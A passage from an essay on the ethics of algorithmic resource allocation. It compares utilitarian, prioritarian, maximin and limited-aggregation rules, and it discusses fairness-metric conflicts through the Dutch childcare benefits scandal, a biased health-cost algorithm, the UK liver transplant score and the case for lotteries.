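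Crisp sets the threshold at the point where compassion stops, since we feel compassion for the poor but not for the rich, even though the rich have less than the super-rich. Holtug doubts that compassion ever stops. Suppose half a population will live for 300 good years and the other half for 100, and that distributing a drug differently would give everyone 200. The equal division still seems better, even though 100 good years is plenty by present standards.

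| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | w₁ + w₂ + … | 680 | 672 | 642 | A, B, C |
| Priority view, square roots | √w₁ + √w₂ + … | 81.4 | 81.8 | 80.1 | B, A, C |
| Priority view, logarithms | ln w₁ + ln w₂ + … | 41.57 | 41.99 | 41.61 | B, C, A |
| Maximin | the lowest w | 20 | 45 | 60 | C, B, A |
| Threshold of 40 | welfare up to 40, then the sum | 380 | 400, then 672 | 400, then 642 | B, C, A |
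| Average of the three groups | (city + towns + highlands) ÷ 3 | 53.3 | 60.7 | 62.7 | C, B, A |

(Scores that add up individuals are in millions.)

The last row is a mistake that an official could easily make by taking the mean of the three regional averages. It favours plan C because it gives one highlander as much weight as six city residents, though the result looks like concern for the worst off. If plan A instead gave the city 20 and the highlands 80, its score would still be 53.3, even though six million people would be at 20 instead of one million.

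### Levelling down

None of these formulas refers to equality, and only the mistaken one refers to groups. Parfit's levelling-down objection applies to the view that plan A is bad simply because it is so unequal. A plan D that left everyone at 20 would make nine million people worse off than under A and nobody better off. If inequality is bad in itself, D must be better than A in at least one way. Most egalitarians would still reject D overall, because they also care about how well off people are, but Parfit finds it absurd that D could be better in any way.

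Larry Temkin replies that the objection assumes that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He rejects this principle because of cases like that of a woman who can either conceive a child now, whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will be happy. Waiting seems better, but it isn't better for the first child, who would never exist. If an outcome can be better without being better for anyone, equality might be valuable in the same way. Temkin's reply shows that the objection needs more support, but it doesn't show that levelling down is good in any respect, so Parfit's defenders can accept the reply and still find nothing good about plan D.

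The priority view avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how people compare with one another. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if no one were lower down. Similarly, the highlanders' gains matter more because 20 is a low level of welfare, and they would matter just as much if everyone else were at 20 too.

For an allocator, though, the dispute may make no practical difference, because an egalitarian and a follower of Parfit could run the same software and disagree only about why it was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem showing that any ranking based on the priority view can also be written as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. In the example, ranking the plans by square roots gives the same order as taking average welfare and subtracting a penalty of 1.8 for plan A, 0.3 for plan B and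 almost nothing for plan C, which leaves 66.2, 66.9 and 64.2.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that anyone who thinks impartially will arrive at the utilitarian rule. He treats a moral judgement about two societies as the choice you would make between them without knowing which place in them was yours. He assumes that you have an equal chance of being each person, and that you choose rationally between gambles by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and choosing the gamble with the largest total. He also assumes that you can compare utilities between people by imagining yourself in each person's circumstances with that person's tastes. For example, to judge whether a dormitory's fish-heavy menu is fair, you have to go by how much the students like fish, not how much you do.

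Behind this veil of ignorance, plan A gives you a 60 percent chance of a welfare level of 80, a 30 percent chance of 60 and a 10 percent chance of 20. Your expected welfare is 68, compared with 67.2 under B and 64.2 under C. These figures are also the average welfare of the whole population under each plan. When the population is the same size under every plan, the average and the sum rank the plans in the same order.

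The main objection is that the argument needs a further premise, that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as its average welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this premise Bernoulli. If you have a welfare of 50 for certain and are offered an even chance of 80 or 20, you might reasonably feel that the chance of gaining 30 doesn't make up for the chance of losing 30. If so, you should judge each plan behind the veil by the average of a concave function of welfare, which is the priority view again. If that function is the square root, you would choose plan B.

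Harsanyi uses people's gambles to measure how much things matter to them. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he infers that $1,000 is worth at least a thousand times as much to them as $5. But someone who enjoys long shots could buy the same ticket without valuing $1,000 that highly. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people behind the veil of ignorance should give extra weight to bad outcomes, whereas maximin gives all the weight to the worst outcome. Her view leads to a rule that weights people by their rank from worst off to best off, with the worst off counting most.

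Harsanyi's second argument, the Aggregation Theorem, does not use the veil. Suppose a planner chooses rationally between gambles, treats everyone alike, and prefers any prospect that is better for some people and worse for nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, the theorem shows that if Bernoulli also holds, the planner must rank outcomes by the sum of people's well-being.

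A planner that adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing can choose an option that gives everyone a worse prospect. For example, a coin toss will give either Carlie 80 and Dave 20, or Dave 80 and Carlie 20, so each can expect 50 on average. The planner could instead give both of them 46 for certain. It prefers the certain 46 because the square roots then add up to about 13.6, compared with 13.4 whichever way the coin lands. Yet the coin toss is the better prospect for both Carlie and Dave.

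A defender of the priority view can answer that the planner already knows somebody will end up at 20, whichever way the coin lands. The theorem still seems to support the sum better than the veil does, at least when an allocator spreads many small risks over the same people and their luck evens out. It is a weaker argument in the three-plan example, because the highlanders under plan A already know where they live and so aren't taking a gamble.

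### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls puts people behind a thicker veil. They choose principles for their society's main institutions without knowing their own position, talents or values, or the odds of being anyone in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thinks maximin is a rational way to choose when people have no good basis for estimating probabilities, when the cautious option guarantees a minimum they can live with and they would give up little to get more, and when the other options could turn out to be intolerable. He argues that all three conditions hold behind the veil, where people choose once and can never renegotiate. Under utilitarianism, someone might lose their freedom of religion for the sake of a larger total. Rawls thinks anyone who would gamble with that freedom for more income doesn't understand what it is to have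 religious convictions.

Harsanyi objects that maximin is an absurd way to make decisions. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so under maximin you should stay, however safe the plane is. Harsanyi adds that using maximin amounts to being almost certain that the worst will happen. He also describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under maximin, the doctor gives it to the cancer patient, who will gain a few months, and lets the other die.

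Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad rule and defends it only for this exceptional choice. He also uses his principle to compare broad classes, such as unskilled workers, by their income, wealth and positions, and never intended it for dividing antibiotics between patients. This is a good defence of Rawls, but it doesn't help an allocator that has to divide antibiotics.

Rawls's own conditions create a more serious problem. Suppose that 20 is an intolerable level of welfare and 45 is a decent one. People behind the veil then have good reason to reject plan A. But they could live with the worst position under either B or C, so the case for caution gives them no reason to prefer C. Rawls later conceded that maximin reasoning alone cannot defeat "restricted utility", a principle that guarantees basic liberties and a social minimum and then maximises average welfare. In this example, restricted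 utility works much like the threshold rule and selects B.

To argue for C over B, Rawls relies on reciprocity, the idea that better-off people should not gain at the expense of the worse off. Moving from C to B gives each city resident 6 more units and takes 15 from each highlander, which reciprocity forbids. City residents could reply that this objection depends on the authority starting from C. If it started from B, moving to C would make them lose for someone else's benefit. So the case for C depends on whether worse-off people have a special right to object, and the veil doesn't settle that.

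### Many small gains against one large loss

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example concerns the size of people's losses more than their position. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with a large audience. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the case from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* and jokes that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

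A utilitarian has to ask how many people are watching, because the total frustration of a large enough audience will outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon objects that each viewer experiences only their own frustration, so no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as Jones's.

A power authority could face a similar choice. Suppose it can either shorten tonight's power cuts by one minute for ten million people or keep one patient's ventilator running. Ten million minutes is about 19 years. If a minute without power is 1 percent as bad as losing a minute of life, the extra minute of cuts is as bad in total as losing about ten weeks of life. If the patient could expect to live another eight years, even a utilitarian would save her.

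But the utilitarian's answer changes if the authority could shorten the cuts by more than about 42 minutes. The priority view only raises this threshold, to about seven hours if the patient's welfare counts ten times as much as everyone else's.

Maximin, the rule that always puts the worst off first, protects the ventilator but can wrongly deny many people a large benefit to give the worst off a small one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical group of people with a serious chronic illness. One of them, Darsh, also gets tension headaches, so he is slightly worse off than the rest. A pill could either stop his headaches from getting a little worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Maximin gives Darsh the pill, even if thousands of others go uncured.

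Some philosophers think that adding up gains and losses across people is the right way to respect them as individuals. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that each person has independent value, so five people being tortured to death is five times worse than one. If the fifth death added nothing, the fifth person wouldn't count. This argument is convincing when the harms are equal, but it is less clear whether it shows that many people each losing power for a few minutes can add up to something as bad as one person's death.

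### Limited aggregation

Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but would save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a principle that explains both judgements. This principle is the best-known form of limited aggregation, the view that smaller harms only sometimes add up to outweigh a larger one.

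*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) explains how partial aggregation works. Each person has a claim against being harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the harm. Claims compete when an allocator can't satisfy them all. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The allocator ignores irrelevant claims, adds up the rest by strength, and satisfies the side with the larger total. In the power shortage, a minute without electricity is irrelevant when compared with a death, so the ventilator stays on whether ten million or ten billion people would gain the minute.

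This seems right, but the principle has a strange consequence. Suppose a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against losing a hand has 10, and a claim against breaking a finger has 1. Suppose also that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Saving 100 hands then beats saving one life, by 1,000 to 100, and saving 10,000 fingers beats saving 100 hands, by 10,000 to 1,000. But saving one life beats saving 10,000 fingers, because claims against a broken finger are too weak to count against a death. Each option loses to another, so software that ranks plans by giving each one a single score can't follow the principle.

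Joe Horton has raised another problem, which the same numbers can illustrate. The 10,000 fingers outweigh the 100 hands. If two deaths are added to the side with the fingers, and one case of paralysis, with a strength of 80, is added to the side with the hands, the side with the fingers gains more claims than the other side, and stronger ones. But the fingers are irrelevant next to paralysis, while the hands are still relevant next to a death, so the hands and the paralysis now win by 1,080 to 200. A central allocator could therefore reach opposite decisions depending on whether it handled two requests separately or together.

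Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, accepts that a result like this would be devastating but argues that a better version of limited aggregation can avoid it. He thinks every version has a milder problem, in which two groups that lose separately win once they are combined and the groups that beat them are combined too, but he doesn't consider this devastating. Horton also argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable results over a series of decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that this argument depends on principles about how choices at different times should fit together, which there are independent reasons to reject. Scanlon himself said that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

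Risk causes the most trouble for an allocator that serves millions. Suppose the extra minute without power gives each of the ten million people a one-in-a-million risk of death, so about ten of them will die. The ex ante version of limited aggregation discounts a claim by how unlikely the harm is, so each of the ten million has only a trivial claim and the authority should save the one ventilator patient.

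Francis thinks the ex ante view can't be right. In one of his examples, a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or a Californian called Ted. The ex ante view favours saving Ted, because each New Yorker's risk is only one in ten thousand.

The rival ex post view instead considers the harms that people will end up suffering. A vaccine might protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child. Every child has good reason to want it, but about 100 will die, so the ex post view seems to forbid it. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive. He concludes that small risks of death should be relevant even when they compete with certain death. If so, the authority can't dismiss the minute as trivial until it knows what the minute does, because under limited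 aggregation ten other deaths could outweigh the ventilator, even though ten million people's inconvenience could not.

### What Rawls's principles would require of an AI

Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Rawls's principles apply to some AI systems, although Rawls wrote about constitutions and economies and hardly mentioned technology. Gabriel begins with what Rawls calls the basic structure, the major institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. These institutions now combine people and technology, and algorithms already help decide who gets bail, welfare payments, public housing and loans.

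Gabriel gives two reasons why principles of justice apply to such systems. First, without regulation, many individual decisions can together produce inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. For instance, a lender's algorithm that labels someone a risk and raises their interest rate makes them more likely to default. Second, the systems deeply affect people's chances in life. Both reasons would clearly apply to an AI that allocated water and power to a whole region.

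The body directing such an allocator would need a justification that people with different moral and religious beliefs could accept, so a company's private goals would not be enough. Developers would have to test it before use and explain in non-technical language how it performs. The allocator would have to apply its rules evenly and respect basic liberties, which Gabriel thinks may now include a right to privacy. It would also have to support fair equality of opportunity, so that people of similar ability have similar prospects whatever their class or race, and make the worst-off people as well off as any alternative design could.

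The demand about the worst off is the strictest. An AI that raised the highlanders from 20 to 45 would be an improvement but would still fall short if a different design could raise them to 60. Gabriel also rejects building the most efficient system and compensating the losers afterwards. Money can't always repair damage to people's social standing, and designers can prevent some inequalities that nobody can undo later.

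Gabriel takes this demand from Rawls and doesn't argue for it separately, so it is only as strong as Rawls's case for preferring C to B. The demand for public justification doesn't depend on that case. A utilitarian authority that chose plan A would still owe the highlanders an explanation they could understand, and a learned formula with millions of parameters would not provide one.

### Leaving the formula unstated

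A point Harsanyi makes about probabilities suggests that a directing body can't avoid this argument by declining to choose a formula, whether it asks the AI for a "fair" plan or lets officials judge each case on its merits. If someone can choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, and they take the first bet, they are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance, even if they have never thought about the odds.

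Choosing a plan implies a weighting in the same way. Suppose a unit of welfare counts as 1 when it goes to someone in the city or towns. In moving from plan A to plan B, the city loses 48 million units, while the towns gain 15 million and the highlands gain 25 million, so the move is an improvement only if a highlander's unit counts as more than 1.32. In moving from B to C, the city and towns together lose 45 million units and the highlands gain 15 million, so a highlander's unit must count as more than 3. A minister who picks plan B without doing any arithmetic is therefore acting as if the figure were between 1.32 and 3.

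One choice gives only a range of possible weights, and the minister may have had other reasons for it, such as a promise to the highlanders. A series of choices narrows the range or shows that the choices are inconsistent. Suppose the water office gives highlanders the same weight as everyone else and refuses to take 3 units from the city to give the highlands 2. The power office gives highlanders four times the weight and takes 4 units from the city to give the highlands 2. If both offices had decided the opposite way, the highlands would have gained the same amount and the city would have lost one unit less. Different weights for different goods can be justified, for instance if people have a stronger claim to water than to power, but otherwise they waste resources.

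Mathematics also limits the form a consistent ranking can take. Suppose an allocator ranks every pair of plans consistently, looks only at how well off people are and not at who they are, and always approves when someone gains and nobody loses. Suppose it also approves of moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one when this narrows the gap between them, ignores people the choice doesn't affect, and never reverses a firm preference because of a tiny change in welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its ranking must then be a version of the priority view, whether or not anyone has written down the function. If it instead always favors the larger gain when two people's interests conflict, its ranking must be the utilitarian sum. Maximin avoids these results by giving the worst off absolute priority, and limited aggregation avoids them by giving up on a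 consistent ranking.

The same applies to an AI without an explicit formula. If developers train it on officials' past decisions, it will probably learn the weights those decisions implied. Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes many times and work out from its choices how many units of one outcome it treats as worth one unit of another. A directing body could run such a test before using the system, publish the weights it found and let the highlanders dispute them.

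## Treating groups as equals

Suppose a water authority rations every home to 300 litres a day. A couple gets 150 litres each, but a family of eight gets 37.5 each. If most of the region's large families belong to one ethnic minority, people in that minority end up with much less water than their neighbours, even though ethnicity isn't part of the rule.

The authority has treated everyone equally by applying the same rule to all of them, but outcomes are unequal because some groups end up noticeably worse off than others. It could ration water by the person instead of by the home. Homes would then get different amounts, but each person's need would count the same. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this treating people as equals, and thought it more fundamental than equal treatment.

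Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, sex or nationality, as the authority would if it gave foreigners a smaller ration. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. The ration per home is an example, unless the authority cannot find out how many people live in each home. An allocator can also have unequal error rates, meaning it makes mistakes about one group more often than about another.

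Under a 1989 UN definition quoted in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a distinction based on grounds such as race or sex is discrimination if it has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. An allocation system can therefore discriminate even if nobody intends it to.

### A conflict between two measures of fairness

A benefits office uses software to flag claims that look fraudulent. It wants the software to be fair to two districts, East and West, with 1,000 claimants each. The share of claims that are fraudulent, called the base rate and written p, is 50 percent in East and 20 percent in West.

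The office might want a flag to be equally reliable in both districts. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who committed fraud, measures this. The office might also want innocent people to face the same risk of being flagged wherever they live. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of innocent people the software flags, measures that risk. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fraudsters the software catches. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each district.

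| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Innocent claimants | 500 | 800 |
| Innocent claimants flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in East is four times as likely to come under suspicion as one in West, although the software is equally reliable in both places and catches the same share of fraudsters.

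Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is unavoidable. In a group of N people, pN are fraudsters and the software flags TPR × pN of them. For every fraudster it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV innocent people, which is one for every four when PPV is 0.8. Multiplying these gives the number of innocent people flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N innocent people in the group gives the false positive rate:

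FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If flags are equally reliable in both groups and the software catches the same share of fraudsters in each, but the fraud rates differ, then the false positive rates must differ too, unless the software never flags an innocent person or never catches a fraudster. The office could lower East's false positive rate to 5 percent while keeping flags equally reliable, but the software would then catch only 20 percent of East's fraudsters, compared with 80 percent of West's.

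Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had accused it of racial bias because its error rates differed between black and white defendants. Chouldechova's 2017 version of the paper reports that 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended. If the tool had the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

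### Which inequality matters

Philosophers disagree about whether the difference in false positives is unfair. Deborah Hellman argues that error rates are a better sign of unfairness than positive predictive value (PPV), because PPV concerns what officials should believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how officials treat people.

Brian Hedden thinks unequal error rates needn't be unfair. His argument uses people who each have a coin with a known bias. For example, one room might have 100 people whose coins land heads 90 percent of the time and 100 whose coins land heads 10 percent of the time. In another room, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. A forecaster predicts heads for every coin that favours heads. About 100 coins land tails in each room, and the forecaster wrongly predicted heads for about 10 of them in the first room and 40 in the second. The false positive rates are therefore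 about 10 and 40 percent, even though the forecaster knew the exact chance for every coin and used it in the same way for everyone.

This example also counts against equal PPV, because a prediction of heads is right 90 percent of the time in one room and 60 percent in the other. Hedden concludes that calibration is the only one of the usual statistical measures that fairness might require. Calibration means, for example, that events given a 60 percent chance happen 60 percent of the time in every group.

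Hedden's argument seems right about the forecaster, but a benefits office also acts on its forecasts. An innocent person's claim to her money in East is no weaker because some of her neighbours cheat. If the office stops payments whenever the software flags someone, innocent people have an 80 percent chance of being paid in East and a 95 percent chance in West. If equal claims deserve equal satisfaction, as Broome holds, innocent people in East have a complaint even if nobody could build more accurate software.

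The seriousness of their complaint depends on what happens after a flag. It may lead only to a letter asking for a payslip, which is a small burden, or to the loss of a month's income, which can mean losing a home. Chouldechova similarly finds that a tool free of predictive bias can still have a much worse impact on one group, depending on how and where courts use it. So the office can remove most of the unfairness by continuing to pay people while it investigates them, even if the philosophical dispute remains unsettled.

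### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities failed to treat groups as equals when they screened applications for childcare benefits. The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for families on low incomes. Any parent who lives there legally and works or studies can qualify, whatever their nationality. From 2013, the tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score applications, and they suspended payments to the families it selected.

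Developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The model used several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". People who weren't Dutch got higher scores. The software approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to civil servants, who had no information about why the scores were high.

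The consequences were often ruinous. The authorities could demand back everything a family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Poorer families had received larger benefits and so owed more. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to keep accusing people.

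Officials also used nationality outside the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The alert covered at most 2.5 percent of these applicants, and officials investigated the rest because of their nationality.

The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is a weak defence, since sorting people by whether they are Dutch is sorting them by nationality. A better defence would be that citizenship made the predictions more accurate. Non-citizens may have made more mistakes, perhaps because they found the forms harder to read. Any risk model scores people partly on how others like them have behaved, so it isn't obvious why nationality should be excluded.

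Records of past errors may partly reflect earlier suspicion of non-citizens. Suppose 10 percent of applications from both citizens and non-citizens contain errors, but officials check 500 of every 1,000 applications from non-citizens and only 100 of every 1,000 from citizens. They will find errors in 50 applications from non-citizens and 10 from citizens. A model that counts unchecked applications as correct will treat non-citizens as five times as risky. Even with perfect records, nationality would have no bearing on whether a parent was entitled to the money, and using it would add to the suspicion that immigrants already face.

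The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and by that June about 42,000 people had come forward as victims and 19,000 had received compensation. Amnesty International objects that the scheme offers no redress for the discrimination itself. Data-driven fraud profiling is still in use, and in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to it, citing the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

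Denmark has used a similar model, which also relies on nationality, to look for people who moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Amnesty International found that 90 percent of the cases opened because of the model were not fraud (Fortune, 2024). That is a PPV of 0.1, or nine innocent people investigated for every fraudster, so accuracy would be a poor defence of this model.

### Health costs in place of health needs

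Banning nationality and ethnicity from a model's inputs would prevent the most obvious direct discrimination but not indirect discrimination, because a postcode can carry much of the same information. The choice of what the model predicts can also cause discrimination, whatever the inputs are.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, a type of software that affects millions of people. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's healthcare costs, which its designers used as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost is an efficient summary of people's health needs and is available in many datasets without cleaning.

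American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Suppose two patients have the same illness, but one usually gets $10,000 of treatment a year and the other $6,000. Software that allocates extra care by predicted spending will give it to the patient who already gets more, even when its predictions for both patients are accurate.

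Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers found this by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. A test of accuracy would not have revealed it, because the software could predict costs equally well for both groups. The fix was fairly simple. They worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

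### Five years of life after a liver transplant

The British system for allocating livers shows how a target can disadvantage a group even when it seems to measure the right thing. According to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, hospitals used to offer livers by region and, within each region, by need. Since March 2018, a national scheme has ranked most adults by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival without a transplant.

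The UK's liver transplant matching algorithm gives no weight to survival beyond five years. The developers chose five years because they had data for that long, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* A patient group had warned in 2015 that this cutoff would underestimate the benefit to younger patients.

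In data from Edinburgh's transplant unit, the model predicts that a typical patient aged 25 to 49 would live about 861 days without a transplant and one aged 60 or over about 263. With a transplant, the predictions are almost the same, 1,573 and 1,599 days, because the model counts only the first 1,826 days. The older patient's score is therefore nearly twice as high, although the two groups are equally ill by standard measures of liver disease. If the younger patient would live another 30 years with a new liver and the older one another 12, the transplant would add about 28 years to the younger patient's life and about 11 to the older one's.

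People under 40 waited longer for liver transplants than older patients even before the scheme. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* found that the gap had grown to 156 days by 2023.

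Whether this is unfair depends on what patients have a claim to. If livers should go to those who will die soonest without one, older patients may deserve their priority, and the score comes close to ranking patients this way. Narayanan and colleagues point out that survival after a transplant hardly affects the ranking, because the five-year limit makes it almost the same for everyone. But the scheme was meant to weigh benefit as well as need. A directing body could have chosen to put the sickest first and defended that choice in public, but here the priority for older patients came from a gap in the data.

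Follow-up studies found that the scheme saved more lives than the old system, though this may be due to either better estimates of need or the move to a national list. The benefit is less clear in later figures. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has varied from 6 to 12 percent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

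Correcting the score has been slow. In 2022 NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score because patients with liver cancer had rarely received livers through it, but kept the five-year limit. In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked for more weight on the years gained after the fifth in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). That September, a draft official review recommended that a new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* response. The policy that took effect in October still included age in the score. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would begin.

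Leaving age out entirely would be a crude solution, because the software would not account for a real difference in how soon patients are likely to die, and it would still not count the decades a young patient could gain. Narayanan and colleagues prefer better data, or an explicit adjustment so that the ages of liver recipients match what society thinks is fair.

### When the same people lose everywhere

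An allocator could have equal error rates for every recognised group and still fail the same individuals repeatedly. Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions aren't a moral concern in themselves. A tenant whom one landlord rejects for a silly reason can usually rent from another. Arbitrariness becomes a concern when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms with the same inputs, because all of them may then reject the same person for no good reason.

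Suppose a million people are eligible for five services, such as housing and childcare, and each service wrongly refuses 10 percent of them. If the services make independent mistakes, about 10 people are refused all five and about 590,000 are refused none. If one allocator runs every service and wrongly refuses the same people each time, 100,000 are refused all five and the other 900,000 are refused none.

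Both cases involve 500,000 wrongful refusals, so an auditor who looked only at the error rate would see no difference. But losing all five services is probably more than five times as bad as losing one, because a family that loses only one may be able to rely on the others. A family without housing support, for example, can perhaps manage if it still has childcare and an income.

The 100,000 people may have little in common except a quirk in their records, such as a surname that two databases spell differently. They don't form an ethnic group or a neighbourhood, so discrimination law may not help them, and they may never learn that others have the same problem.

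This argument applies only to refusals that lack a good reason. If five offices refuse a millionaire for being too rich, the millionaire has no complaint about their consistency. It also matters how independent the alternatives are, because five offices with separate software may still make the same mistake if they all buy their data from one company.

### The case for lotteries

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that software should often allocate partly by chance. They build on Broome's case for lotteries, which give everyone with a claim a chance. If software fills 500 places by rank alone, the 501st person has no chance, even if her claim is almost as strong as the 500th person's.

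Rankings can also be more precise than the evidence behind them. The liver scheme calculates scores to five decimal places, and if two patients still tie, the liver goes to the one with the lower registration number, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). No model can predict survival that exactly, so a difference in the fifth decimal place is not evidence that one patient has a stronger claim.

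Lotteries would also help people whom every service would otherwise reject, as long as each service held its own draw. They would help allocators learn too, because, as Jain, Creel and Wilson point out, if every decision-maker chooses the same candidates, none of them finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. A housing office that sometimes helped people with middling scores could discover that its software had underestimated them.

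One objection to a lottery is that it ignores information about need. Suppose two patients need the only intensive-care bed, and whichever one gets it will survive. Without it, one has a 90 percent chance of dying and the other has a 30 percent chance. If the hospital gives the bed to the sicker patient, the expected number of deaths is 0.3. If it tosses a coin, the number is 0.6. Over 1,000 such pairs, tossing a coin would lead to about 300 more deaths than always choosing the sicker patient. A weighted lottery that gave the sicker patient a 75 percent chance of getting the bed would still lead to about 150 more.

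When one patient is much more likely to die than another, choosing between them by lot causes far too many extra deaths to justify giving everyone a chance. The number falls as their risks become more alike. If their chances of dying without treatment are 51 and 49 percent, tossing a coin instead of treating the patient at higher risk leads to about 10 more deaths per 1,000 pairs. If the estimates are too rough to tell the patients apart, it may lead to none. The strongest case is therefore for partial randomisation, in which the allocator serves people with clearly greater needs first and draws lots among those whose scores are too close to separate.

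Someone still has to decide which scores are too close to tell apart, and the person just outside that band gets no chance, like the 501st person in the ranking. This seems tolerable if the band reflects the real uncertainty in the scores. But a lottery can't correct a biased score. If software underestimates Black patients' needs because it uses predicted costs to measure need, many of those patients will never enter the lottery.

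### Small minorities that always lose

Harsanyi's argument for maximising total welfare is most appealing when people who lose from one decision gain from the next. It is less appealing when the same small community loses every time, perhaps because it lives at the far end of the water network.

Suppose 10,000 people live in such a community, in a region of 10 million where everyone starts at a welfare level of 70. A decision lowers each member's welfare by 1 unit and raises everyone else's by 0.002. The community loses 10,000 units and the rest of the region gains 19,980, so the total rises. After fifty decisions like this, the community's members have fallen from 70 to 20 and everyone else has gained 0.1, which they would hardly notice. If the losses had fallen on 10,000 people chosen at random each time, everyone could have expected to lose 0.05 and gain 0.1.

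The priority view eventually protects the community, because the community's losses count for more as it gets worse off. An allocator that adds up the logarithms of people's welfare stops approving these decisions once the community's welfare has fallen to about 35, half of where it began. If the gain to everyone else were 0.02 instead of 0.002, the allocator wouldn't stop until the community's welfare had fallen to about 3.5.

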